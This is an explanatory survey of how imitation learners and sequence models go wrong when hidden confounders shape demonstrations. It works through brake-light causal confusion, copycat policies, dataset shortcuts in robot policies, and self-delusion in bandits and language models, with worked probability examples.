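# Hidden confounders when sequence models learn to imitate mixtures of agents

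## The problem of imitating many agents at once

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of other agents acting. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a way of behaving from one or more proficient agents, whom the field collectively calls "the expert". Grouping them together matters because large collections of behaviour come from many agents with different knowledge and goals, which the recordings usually leave out. A model trained on such a collection learns correlations that held for the agents who produced it. Some of these correlations stop holding when the model acts in those agents' place, and more data of the same sort does not always fix this.

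A demonstrator is any agent, human or machine, whose recorded behaviour serves as training data. Most papers call it an "expert", even when it isn't especially skilled. The imitator is the model that trains on the demonstrations and then acts.

### Learning from recordings

The oldest and simplest method is behavioural cloning, which dates from the late 1980s. ALVINN, an early driving system, used it to map camera input directly to control commands. Each training example pairs a situation s with the action a that the demonstrator took in it. The imitator's policy π gives each action a probability in each situation. Training adjusts π to minimise the sum of −log π(a | s) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train a program to label photographs, and it needs neither a reward nor a demonstrator on hand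 to answer questions. Unlike a photograph's label, however, an action changes the situation that comes next.

A sequence model predicts each element of a sequence from the elements before it. A language model does this with pieces of text, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats its training as a special case of behavioural cloning, in which the people who wrote the text are the demonstrators and the next word is the action. A sequence model can also train on driving logs, in which observations alternate with actions. Because it uses the whole history, not just the current observation, it can infer facts that no single observation contains.

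### Hidden variables, confounders and interventions

A hidden variable is something that influenced the recorded behaviour but was not itself recorded. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down for ice they cannot see because they have heard the weather forecast. The driving log records their low speed but not the forecast. By convention, Θ stands for the hidden variable and θ for a particular value, such as "ice" or "no ice".

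A confounder is a common cause of two things whose connection one wants to understand. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) describes a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthier patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive ones will be associated with worse outcomes, because illness affects both the prescription and the outcome. An analyst with records of the patients' earlier health can compare treatments among patients who were equally ill. Without those records, the confounder is hidden, and a model fitted to the data will use the false association. On the winter road, ice is the confounder because it changes both how people drive and what the car does when someone brakes.

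Kaddour and colleagues use an espresso machine to illustrate the difference between conditioning and intervention. A working gauge that reads zero is strong evidence that the boiler has no pressure. If someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the reading is no evidence about the boiler. Conditioning means updating one's beliefs on an event as if one had passively observed it. An intervention, written do(a), sets the event from outside, so the event is no evidence about its usual causes, though its effects still can be. Driving fast on purpose gives a driver no reason to think the road is dry, but if the car then skids, the driver has good reason to think the road is icy.

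### The pooled model as a mixture

A sequence model that has learned its training data well behaves as if it were guessing which demonstrator it is looking at. Its prediction for the next action is an average over the possible values of the hidden variable:

P(a | history) = Σ P(a | θ, history) P(θ | history), summed over θ.

The first factor is the probability that a demonstrator with hidden value θ would take a given action next. The second is the probability of that value, given everything so far. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) writes the formula for language models, with θ as the writer's intention, emotional state or anything else the writer had and the model lacks. Training fits the left-hand side directly, so the model's predictions average over θ without anyone programming the right-hand side, even when no one knows what the hidden variable is.

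By Bayes' rule, the weight on each θ is proportional to how common θ is, multiplied by the probability of each past action and each past observation given θ. Past actions and observations therefore both count as evidence about the hidden variable, and the problem comes entirely from counting the actions.

Take two kinds of demonstrator, equally common, who repeatedly choose between action 1 and action 2. One kind chooses action 1 with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. For the first action the pooled model gives

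0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Now action 1 occurs. The probability of the kind that favours action 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the model's prediction for a second action 1 becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

After two choices of action 1 in a row, the predicted probability of action 1 is about 0.89. These are correct predictions, since someone who has just chosen action 1 probably likes action 1. But suppose the model itself, rather than a demonstrator of either kind, produced the first action by a random 50:50 draw. The model will still move to 0.82, and whether this is a mistake depends on what Θ is.

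### When sampling from the mixture is harmless

Suppose the two kinds are tea drinkers and coffee drinkers, and only a person's drink orders depend on their kind. The imitator orders tea first with probability 0.5 and then again with probability 0.82, so it orders tea twice with probability 0.41. The demonstrators order tea twice with the same probability, 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. The probabilities also match for two coffees (0.41) and for each mixed order (0.09), and they match for sequences of any length.

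The imitator gradually settles on one kind of person to imitate. Its first order is random, but it makes one kind more likely, and later orders mostly fit that kind. The imitator is therefore right to treat its own actions as evidence here. If it discounted its past orders, it would order tea with probability 0.5 each time and order it twice with probability 0.25, so it would lack the consistency that nearly every demonstrator has.

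By a theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in game theory in 1953, an agent that randomizes at each step can match one that picks a complete plan at random at the start and sticks to it. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) spells out the construction for agents that see only part of their world. At each step, the randomizing agent considers the plans that could have produced the history so far, and picks an action with probability proportional to the total weight of those plans that recommend it. A plan's weight is the probability that the other agent picks it at the start. Every finite path through the world has the same probability under both schemes, because the numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the next, leaving the total weight of the plans that fit the whole path.

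Since the paths match, the average reward does too, so the imitation gap (the difference in average reward between demonstrator and imitator) is zero. This guarantee is modest, because if half the demonstrators were incompetent, the imitator will be incompetent half the time. The result also requires the imitator to use its full history, and it requires the random choice of plan to be independent of the state of the world, a condition that hidden confounders break.

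### When it is harmful

The same numbers can describe a different example. One of two roads is open and the other is blocked, and this stays fixed for the whole episode. The demonstrators have heard the traffic news and take the open road with probability 0.9 each time, but the imitator hasn't heard the news. Θ is now the state of the roads.

The pooled model is the same as before, and so is the distribution of the actions it generates. The damage shows only when one compares the actions with the roads:

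| Two choices in a row | Demonstrators | Imitator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both on the open road | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| One on each road | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Both on the blocked road | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Some of the imitator's error is unavoidable, because without the news its first choice can be right at most half the time, whatever the training method. The avoidable part appears once the imitator receives feedback. Suppose that after each choice a roadside signal reports whether the chosen road is open, and that the signal is right three times in four. If the imitator takes road 1 and the signal reports it blocked, road 1 is open with probability 0.25. A sensible imitator would weight the demonstrators' habits by that probability and choose road 1 again with probability 0.30. The pooled model also counts its own choice of road 1 as evidence that road 1 is open (0.9 against 0.1). This outweighs the signal,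 so the model chooses road 1 again with probability 0.70. Averaged over all cases, its second choice is right 54% of the time, against 60% for an imitator that doesn't treat its own first choice as evidence.

The correct prediction for a demonstrator in the same position would have been 0.70. The formula is sound; the error is applying it to an action that no informed person took. Vuorio and colleagues describe a self-driving car that infers from its own high speed that there can be no ice. Ortega and colleagues get the same result in an example with a prize in one of two boxes, and call it self-delusion. They propose treating the model's past actions as interventions, which removes the factor for those actions and keeps the factor for observations.

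The test for any hidden variable Θ is whether, given the history and the action just taken, knowing Θ would still help predict what happens next in the world or how well the action turns out. If not, Θ affects only the actions, and sampling from the pooled model reproduces the demonstrators' behavior. If so, Θ also affects the world, and the imitator will draw wrong conclusions from its own actions. Discounting those actions as evidence about Θ helps in the road example but makes the imitation worse in the tea-drinker example. We can't tell the two cases apart from the action sequences, because they are identical in this example.

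### Four kinds of hidden variable

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) divides hidden confounders by whether the demonstrator could see them. In its airline pricing example, the staff who set profit margins know about seasons and upcoming events, which the data set lacks, but they don't know the fluctuating operating costs, which also affect the final price. With two further cases, this division covers most of what can be missing from a recording.

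Information that the demonstrator had but the imitator lacks is usually called privileged information. It often arises by design. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a common approach in robotics, where engineers train an expert in simulation with access to the full state, then use it to supervise a learner that gets only some of the features. Privileged information nearly always affects what happens in the world, which is why people seek it out. If it stays constant within an episode, as Vuorio and colleagues assume, the imitator has a chance to infer it from how the world responds.

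**The demonstrator's identity** includes skill, taste, habits and goals. It often affects only the actions, as with the tea drinker, and is then harmless. It stops being harmless when it correlates with circumstances. If cautious drivers live mostly where it snows, an imitator that happens to drive cautiously will treat its own driving as evidence of snow. Identity can also matter in conversation, because the other party's replies may depend on who the speaker really is.

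**Noise that persists over time.** Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, consider a pilot who tries to fly a small drone straight in a steady wind. The recorded action is the intended one plus a disturbance,

aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁,

where π is now the pilot's own policy and u is the push of the wind. The push uₜ₋₁ also disturbed the previous action, and through it the drone's present position sₜ. Position and recorded action therefore share a cause, and a learner may conclude that a drone on the left should turn further left. In this model each disturbance affects two successive actions. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) allows it to affect any number.

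This kind doesn't fit the test well. The wind affects the drone's position only through the recorded actions, so a model with the full history, flying in still air, would reproduce the recorded flights, including the unwanted swerves. In new wind, the copied swerves would add to the ones the wind causes. Part of the problem is that the recording contains what the drone did, not what the pilot intended. Shao and colleagues also allow the noise to affect the world directly, in which case it counts as harmful under the test without this extra reasoning.

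The rule for choosing which recordings to keep can create misleading correlations, and the recordings themselves may not reveal the rule. This happens when the rule selects on a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Looking only at cases where the collider took a certain value makes those two variables correlated, even if they were independent before. Suppose travellers choose a road by tossing a coin, and the archive keeps only those who arrived. Everyone in the archive then seems to have known which road was open, even though there was no informed demonstrator and no common cause. An imitator trained on this archive will infer from its own choice of road that the road is open. A user who asks a model for successful behaviour applies a similar filter after training.

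### Five views of the failure

Researchers explain the failure in five ways, and they do not always have the same hidden variable in mind. One explanation is that imitators rely on the wrong cues, inputs that accompanied the demonstrators' actions without causing them. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model mistakes its own actions for evidence. Swamy and colleagues, in their work on unobserved contexts, blame a shift between the situations in the training data and those the imitator creates for itself, and they hold that practice in the environment cures it. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) argues that whether imitation is possible at all depends on the causal diagram, which shows what causes what. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), the latest work in this school, reports that every method tested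 that ignored confounding failed to learn meaningful behaviour on its confounded tasks. The most hopeful view is that a rich enough context reveals which agent to imitate, so that little remains hidden. Researchers disagree about whether recorded demonstrations can suffice when nobody knows the causal diagram, and whether asking a model for success selects good agents or merely lucky ones. They also give different reasons to expect, or not to expect, the failure in language models after further training, and they disagree about whether a model of past human behaviour can predict how people would respond to a change.

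## The view that imitators rely on the wrong cues

Reliance on misleading cues is usually called causal confusion. The idea that it explains many failures of behavioural cloning goes back to de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They argue that an imitator may see everything that mattered to the demonstrator and still fail, because it also sees something that accompanied the demonstrator's action without causing it.

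### The brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. One imitator trains on images of the road and the dashboard, and another trains on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

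Suppose a stop lasts 20 video frames. The light is off in the first frame, when the driver has only just reacted to a pedestrian, and on in the other 19. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore right in 19 of the 20 frames, even though it ignores pedestrians. When the imitator is driving, however, the light stays off until the imitator brakes, so an imitator that follows this rule never starts braking. An imitator that also got the first frame right would be safe, but such frames are rare, so errors on them add little to the training loss.

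In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, X stands for the current inputs, A for the demonstrator's action, and Z for the previous inputs and action. Z influences all the current inputs. Some, such as the pedestrian, cause A, while others, such as the brake light, do not. The light still correlates with A because a driver who was braking a moment ago has switched it on and probably still has the pedestrian ahead. Z is therefore a confounder, though the recording usually contains it. Once the imitator takes over, its own actions enter Z, and the correlation between light and pedestrian changes, although the demonstrator's reason for braking does not.

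"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" models any change in the inputs X as an intervention, so a robust imitator has to predict the action A given do(X). For example, it has to predict that the demonstrator would not brake if someone switched the dashboard brake light on by hand. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that a model that gets all such predictions right must have the correct causal graph, which shows which inputs cause the action.

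Giving an imitator more information can improve its predictions of the demonstrator but make it perform worse when it acts. De Haan and colleagues treat this as the telltale sign of causal confusion. Others attribute it to ordinary distribution shift, which practice in the environment would correct.

### Tests with a planted cue

To produce the symptom, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the imitator's input in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the image. The comparison imitators had the same architecture and demonstrations but were not given the previous action.

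All the imitators reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Imitators with the cue needed many more demonstrations than those without it to earn the same reward, or never earned that reward. In Pong, the imitator with the cue predicted the demonstrator better but played worse.

These tests show that a planted cue can do harm, but not how often natural cues do. As evidence about natural cues, de Haan and colleagues reproduce a result by Wang and colleagues, who trained imitators to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's past positions. With the history, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out data was 0.834 and the distance driven was 144.92. Without it, perplexity was worse, at 0.989, but the distance rose to 268.95 and average collisions fell from 6.49 to 3.38, though with a wide spread. De Haan and colleagues call this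 strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The pattern certainly fits causal confusion, but the comparison doesn't identify which cue in the history made the driving worse.

### Searching over input masks

Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs the imitator should ignore.

1. Split the input into n separate factors. The simpler tasks already supply these. For the Atari games, a neural network compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers, each of which should ideally capture one feature of the scene.
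2. Train one network for every possible choice of inputs. A mask G is a string of n zeros and ones, where 1 keeps a factor and 0 hides it, so there are 2ⁿ masks. For each training example, draw G at random and give the network both the masked input and the mask: π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The one network then behaves as 2ⁿ different imitators.
3. Choose a mask by trial episodes or by asking the demonstrator. In a trial episode, the imitator acts with one mask and receives a total reward. A linear regression on the episodes so far gives each factor a weight, and the next mask is more likely to include factors with high weights. The alternative is to collect situations in which the masks lead to very different actions, ask the demonstrator what to do there, and favour the masks that agree with the answers.

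With 30 factors there are over a billion masks, too many to try. The regression makes the search feasible because it needs only one weight per factor, but it assumes that each factor helps or hurts independently of the others.

On MountainCar and Hopper, trial episodes led to the correct mask and recovered most of the lost reward after a few tens of episodes. GAIL, an alternative that trains an imitator through interaction until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, also did well on Hopper but needed about 1,500 episodes. On the Atari games, the trial method improved all three imitators and removed the cue's effect entirely in Pong and UpNDown. Asking the demonstrator helped on the two simpler tasks but not on Atari.

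De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the remedy only in synthetic settings simpler than the real problems. The remedy also depends on the factors being separate. When they mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation, reward fell from −137 to −145 when the remedy used trial episodes and from −140 to −165 when it used questions to the demonstrator.

Unlike behavioural cloning, the remedy also requires either a reward or an available demonstrator. Their attempt to do without both used standard methods of causal discovery, which check whether an input still carries information about the action once the past is known, and it failed. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the planted cue shared 0.654. Given the past, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 respectively, so none of the inputs looked like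 a cause, and the planted cue kept the most information. The simulated physics is deterministic, so the past already fixes the car's position and speed, and observing them again adds nothing.

### Offline remedies for copying past actions

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, pointed out that the planted cue in all these experiments was the previous action. They focused on this case and called it the copycat problem, which is also known as latching. A driver who waits at a red light and leaves on green repeats the previous action in every frame but one. An imitator that always repeats the previous action predicts nearly all of the driver's actions correctly but never drives off. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when successive actions correlate strongly and the imitator can infer past actions from what it sees,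 as it often can from two consecutive frames.

Their remedy trains two networks against each other. An encoder compresses the history into a few features, from which the imitator predicts the current action. An adversary is trained to recover the previous action from the same features, and the encoder is penalised when the adversary succeeds. The adversary also receives the current action, so the encoder has to discard only the information about the previous action that does not help to predict the current one, rather than all of it. A further penalty on the total information in the features discourages the encoder from keeping other irrelevant cues.

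On partially observed versions of six simulated robot tasks, this method beat the other offline methods or came close to the best of them. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot, reward rose from 592 to 1,296, against 2,428 for the demonstrator. In Humanoid it rose only from 565 to 671, against 4,963. An imitator can evidently become much better at the task while becoming much worse at predicting the demonstrator. On Hopper, the imitator trained with the adversary alone earned more than twice the reward of plain cloning (683 against 293), although its error in predicting held-out actions was about ten times as high.

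The method requires knowing in advance which cue is misleading. It worked mainly on low-dimensional inputs, and Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement on images yet.

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied the problem with image inputs in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*. One part of their network reads the image history and learns to predict the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, so training does little to make it store the previous action. A second part combines the first part's features with the current image and chooses the action. They compared this method with earlier remedies in CARLA, a driving simulator, using 100 hours of demonstrations. The table gives the mean number of successful episodes in the same town and weather as the training data.

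| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current image only | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Image history, no remedy | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| Random removal of past images | 70.1 | 35.6 |
| Adversary of Wen and colleagues | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on moments when the action changes | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| 150,000 extra labels from the demonstrator | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| Prediction of the change in action | 78.1 | 52.0 |

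History helped a great deal here, unlike in Wang's experiment. Chuang and colleagues withheld the car's speed, and a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. But the imitator with history was also copying. The researchers tested this by taking moments when the car was moving and the imitator chose to drive on, and replacing all the past images with copies of the current one, which made the car seem to be standing still. Although the current image was the same, the imitator without a remedy chose to stop in 40.88% of cases, compared with 16.18% with their method. History can therefore improve an imitator overall and still mislead it, so a drop in performance is not a reliable test for causal confusion.

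*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for masking misleading cues that need not be identified in advance. The demonstrator starts from randomly chosen states. No driving has happened yet at the first moment for a brake light to reflect, so the light is unrelated to the randomised state. For each factor of the input, the algorithm looks for a variable in the starting state that correlates both with that factor and with what the demonstrator does in the next few steps. If it finds none, it masks the factor.

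They prove that, with unlimited recordings, the method never masks an input that influences the demonstrator, although it may keep some useless ones. The proof assumes a technical continuity condition and a demonstrator whose way of acting doesn't change over time, who reacts to an input within a fixed number of steps, and who uses only inputs that reflect the true state. In practice, the method needs control over the starting state and access to its variables, which archives of old recordings rarely offer. It also needs inputs that separate cleanly. In two small simulated tasks, it performed nearly as well as an imitator whose misleading cue a person had erased by hand, though a gap remained in the robot-arm task.

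Removing a known cue may also leave others that carry the same information. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its last velocity command. When the command was withheld, the policy used the drone's measured velocity as a shortcut instead.

### Whether newer policies still copy

Many recent robot policies are diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short series of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these policies also copy their previous actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one, then divided its error on the demonstrations by its error on the imitator's own behaviour. A ratio above 1 means that the imitator's actions are more predictable than the demonstrator's, which is what copying would cause.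 Older policies, which output a single best guess, scored above 1, while diffusion policies scored between roughly 0.01 and 0.1.

Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies use past actions too little. The ratio alone can't establish this, since random variation between samples would also make actions less predictable. The conclusion gets more support from their remedy, which was to train the policy to reproduce its past actions as well as predict future ones, almost the reverse of what Wen and colleagues did. On four real-world tasks that required memory, such as counting scoops, this policy succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with history but without the extra training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

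In a follow-up from MIT, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) question how much of this concerns past actions. They trained nearly 200 policies with different architectures, amounts of data and lengths of history. With a suitable architecture and enough data, just adding history often worked. In one real-world task, the robot had to move exactly two scoops of marshmallows and then press a button, and 100 demonstrations were enough for a policy that used 92 time steps of history. The architecture that Torne and colleagues used did badly in many of the comparisons. Part of the benefit of their method also came from freezing the network that processes images, which they had treated as a way to save memory.

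Agarwal and colleagues suspect that policies with long histories fail because they overfit small datasets, which is a different diagnosis from causal confusion. An overfitted imitator predicts new demonstrations badly, whereas a causally confused one predicts them well but still acts badly. More demonstrations of the same kind should reduce overfitting, but they need not fix causal confusion when the misleading cue is reliable in all of them. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has yet rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies. According to *BPP* (2026), most of the best robot policies use only the current observation. *BPP* instead uses a vision-language model to pick out a few key moments from the past.

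### Shortcuts from pooled robot data

The brake light misleads because of one demonstrator's past actions, but pooling demonstrations from many laboratories creates another kind of misleading cue. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many separate datasets. In simulation, they told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different dataset.

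Their explanation is that each laboratory films its own tasks in its own surroundings. The policy can identify the source dataset from the scene, and the source dataset narrows down the action, so the policy can predict well while ignoring the instruction. The source is a hidden confounder because it influences both what the camera records and what the robot does, and the policy doesn't receive it as an input. The error can occur at the first step, before the policy has taken any actions that it could misread or copy.

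Xing and colleagues calculate how strong the false association is in a simple case. Two equally large datasets have no tasks and no camera viewpoints in common, and within each dataset task and viewpoint are independent. Knowing the viewpoint then reveals exactly one bit about the task, namely which dataset it belongs to. Relative to the average entropy (total uncertainty) of tasks and viewpoints, this is

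4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and of the viewpoints within each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C = 0 and the association is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C = 8 and the value falls to 1/3. Yet the viewpoint still reveals the dataset with certainty, so variety within each dataset only dilutes the shortcut.

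Overlap between the datasets can remove the association between viewpoint and task, but the proportions have to match as well. Xing and colleagues state an upper bound on the association that falls to zero when the datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints, but this cannot hold in general. Suppose two laboratories film the same two tasks from the same two viewpoints. One uses the first task 90% of the time and, independently, the first viewpoint 90% of the time, while the other favours the second of each to the same degree. In the pooled data, the viewpoint still predicts the task correctly 82% of the time.

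*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a real-world experiment showing that unequal proportions in the training data can lead a policy to rely on the wrong cue. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally otherwise, since a horizontal pull would make the upper book fall. The two motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with a different background colour. Against the white background, which mostly accompanied horizontal pulls, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. Finding the demonstrations that caused the failures and then rebalancing the dataset raised the success rate to 84%.

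Xing and colleagues also tested their explanation on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained extensively on robot data, on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded 20% of the time. Adding a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75%. Generating artificial images of each task from the other viewpoint raised it to 55%. In a simulated test, however, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced success on new combinations of task and viewpoint to zero, because each task had its own viewpoint and the extra ones created new shortcuts. These experiments are small, and Xing and colleagues do not identify which cues policies rely on in the full collection.

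Work from 2026 mostly tries to make such policies attend to their instructions. *CofactVLA* (2026) compares the policy's normal computation with its computation when the instruction is hidden, and uses the difference to suppress visual shortcuts. It reports a gain of 52.3 percentage points in real-robot success under unfamiliar conditions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traces the visual shortcut to the early layers of the network. But *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) documents the opposite error, in which the policy relies on the instruction over what the camera shows after someone has moved the target. If demonstrations nearly always pair an instruction with the same location, the instruction becomes a misleading cue, and giving it more weight would make this error worse.

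## The view that a model mistakes its own actions for evidence

A model can use exactly the right history, predict the demonstrators perfectly and still go wrong once its own actions replace theirs in that history. Ortega and colleagues describe this problem as self-delusion, and others call it auto-suggestive delusion. It differs from the brake light example, where the imitator goes wrong because it relies on the wrong input.

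### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Θ is the number of the box with the prize, and each value has probability 1/2. An expert who knows Θ always opens the box with the prize. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened (a) and what was inside, but the records omit Θ.

The model is a good predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box a, only Θ = a fits that choice, so P(Θ = a | a) = 1 and

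P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1, summed over θ.

Every record confirms this. Now suppose the model chooses the box itself by sampling from its prediction of what the expert would do. It picks each box half the time, and whichever it picks, it still predicts the prize with certainty. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. An action that nobody based on Θ leaves the probabilities of Θ as they were, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2 and

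P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2.

The two formulas differ only in the weights on θ. If the model's input included Θ, the weights would be the same in both formulas, and it wouldn't matter who had acted.

In this one-step example, the delusion doesn't make the choice any worse, since nobody can find the prize more than half the time without knowing Θ. Only the forecast is wrong, which causes problems when something later depends on it. A planner that relied on the forecast would assign no value to looking inside the box before committing to that box. And when the frog does turn up, the model encounters an event that it gave probability zero and that never appears in its training data.

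The correct calculation also requires knowing what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the action came first and determined Θ, then P(θ | do(a)) would equal P(θ | a). For example, if the host always put the prize in whichever box the player chose, the player would be right to feel certain that the prize was in that box.

### The rule for longer sequences

Suppose the expert acts and observes many times while Θ stays fixed. After t rounds, the pooled model's weight on θ is proportional to

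P(θ) × Π P(aₖ | θ, earlier history) × P(oₖ | θ, earlier history, aₖ),

where the product runs over the rounds k = 1, …, t and oₖ is the observation that follows action aₖ. If the model chose the actions itself, the weight should instead be proportional to

P(θ) × Π P(oₖ | θ, earlier history, aₖ).

The corrected weights no longer include the likelihoods of the actions. The observation factors are still conditioned on the actions, because what an agent sees depends on what it did. To choose its next action, the imitator averages the experts' behaviour over θ using these weights. Ortega and colleagues also allow Θ to change from round to round, which adds a factor for each new value.

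The idea goes back to Ortega and Braun's *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009). They consider a designer who has a tailor-made agent for each possible environment but doesn't know which environment will occur. The designer wants a single agent that behaves, on average, as much like the right tailor-made one as possible. For pure prediction, the solution is the ordinary Bayesian mixture. They argue that this solution fails when the agent produces some of the data itself.

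Their example is a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to simulate more data. She would never refit the model to the simulated data as though it were new information. Suppose someone then feeds the simulated data into the real source, and the source's next output depends on it. She should learn from that output, and she must account for the simulated data when interpreting it, but the simulated data is still not evidence about the source.

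This problem does not arise in most work on control, because engineers treat an action as a setting they choose and don't include the probability of choosing it in their calculations. The error becomes possible when one model predicts both actions and observations, as a sequence model does.

The corrected rule is Thompson sampling, an established method for acting under uncertainty. At each step, the agent draws one value of θ at random according to its current weights and acts as the expert would if that value were true. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) develops this connection.

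In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), the same two researchers prove that the rule's behaviour converges to that of the right expert if there are finitely many hypotheses and two conditions hold, boundedness and consistency. Boundedness means, roughly, that sometimes acting on wrong hypotheses can't build up unlimited evidence against the true one. Consistency means that if the agent can't tell two hypotheses apart while following the right expert's policy, both must recommend the same actions, because otherwise the agent might never find out which to follow.

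They also compared the rule with Gittins indices, a method that plans its exploration in advance, on slot machines with ten levers. Both eventually did equally well, but Gittins indices did much better early on. The rule never picks an action to gain information, because the experts it imitates already know the answer and don't search for it.

### Five arms

Ortega and colleagues apply both rules to a five-armed bandit, a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The demonstrator knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator starts by assigning each arm a probability of 0.20 of being the best.

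Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, the weight on arm 3 being best is

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030,

and the weight on each of the other four is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015.

Its belief in arm 3 becomes 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 disappear, which leaves weights of 0.05 and 0.15, and the belief falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 0.08.

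A failed pull therefore makes the conditioning imitator more confident in the arm that failed. Pulling an arm multiplies its odds against any other arm by 6, while the missing payoff divides them by only 3. After three failures in a row on the same arm, the belief in it is 0.67 with conditioning and 0.01 with intervention. If the demonstrator were less skilled and pulled the best arm less than 3/7 of the time, a failure would lower the belief in the failed arm even with conditioning.

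Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each rule. The digits below are the arms pulled, and arm 1 is the best.

| Run | Own actions as evidence | Own actions as interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| 2 | 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| 3 | 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

In its first run, the conditioning imitator pulled arm 3 nineteen times out of twenty and received five payoffs, the average for a bad arm. Its second run went well because it happened to settle on the best arm. In its third run it settled on arm 2. The intervening imitator tried several arms in every run and ended mostly on arm 1. These six short runs are only an illustration, and the arithmetic is stronger support for the argument.

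The repetition resembles the copycat problem, but hiding the imitator's past actions would not be a good remedy here, because the imitator needs them to match each payoff to the arm that produced it. It should use its past actions for that purpose without treating its choice of them as evidence about the hidden confounder.

### A model's own words

In text, actions and observations are both words. Suppose a user types the first word, x₁, a language model generates the second, x₂, and the user types the third, x₃. Let θ be whatever the people who write such text know or intend. To predict the fourth word, the weight on each θ should be proportional to

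P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

An ordinary language model also multiplies in P(x₂ | θ, x₁), as if the user had written the second word too.

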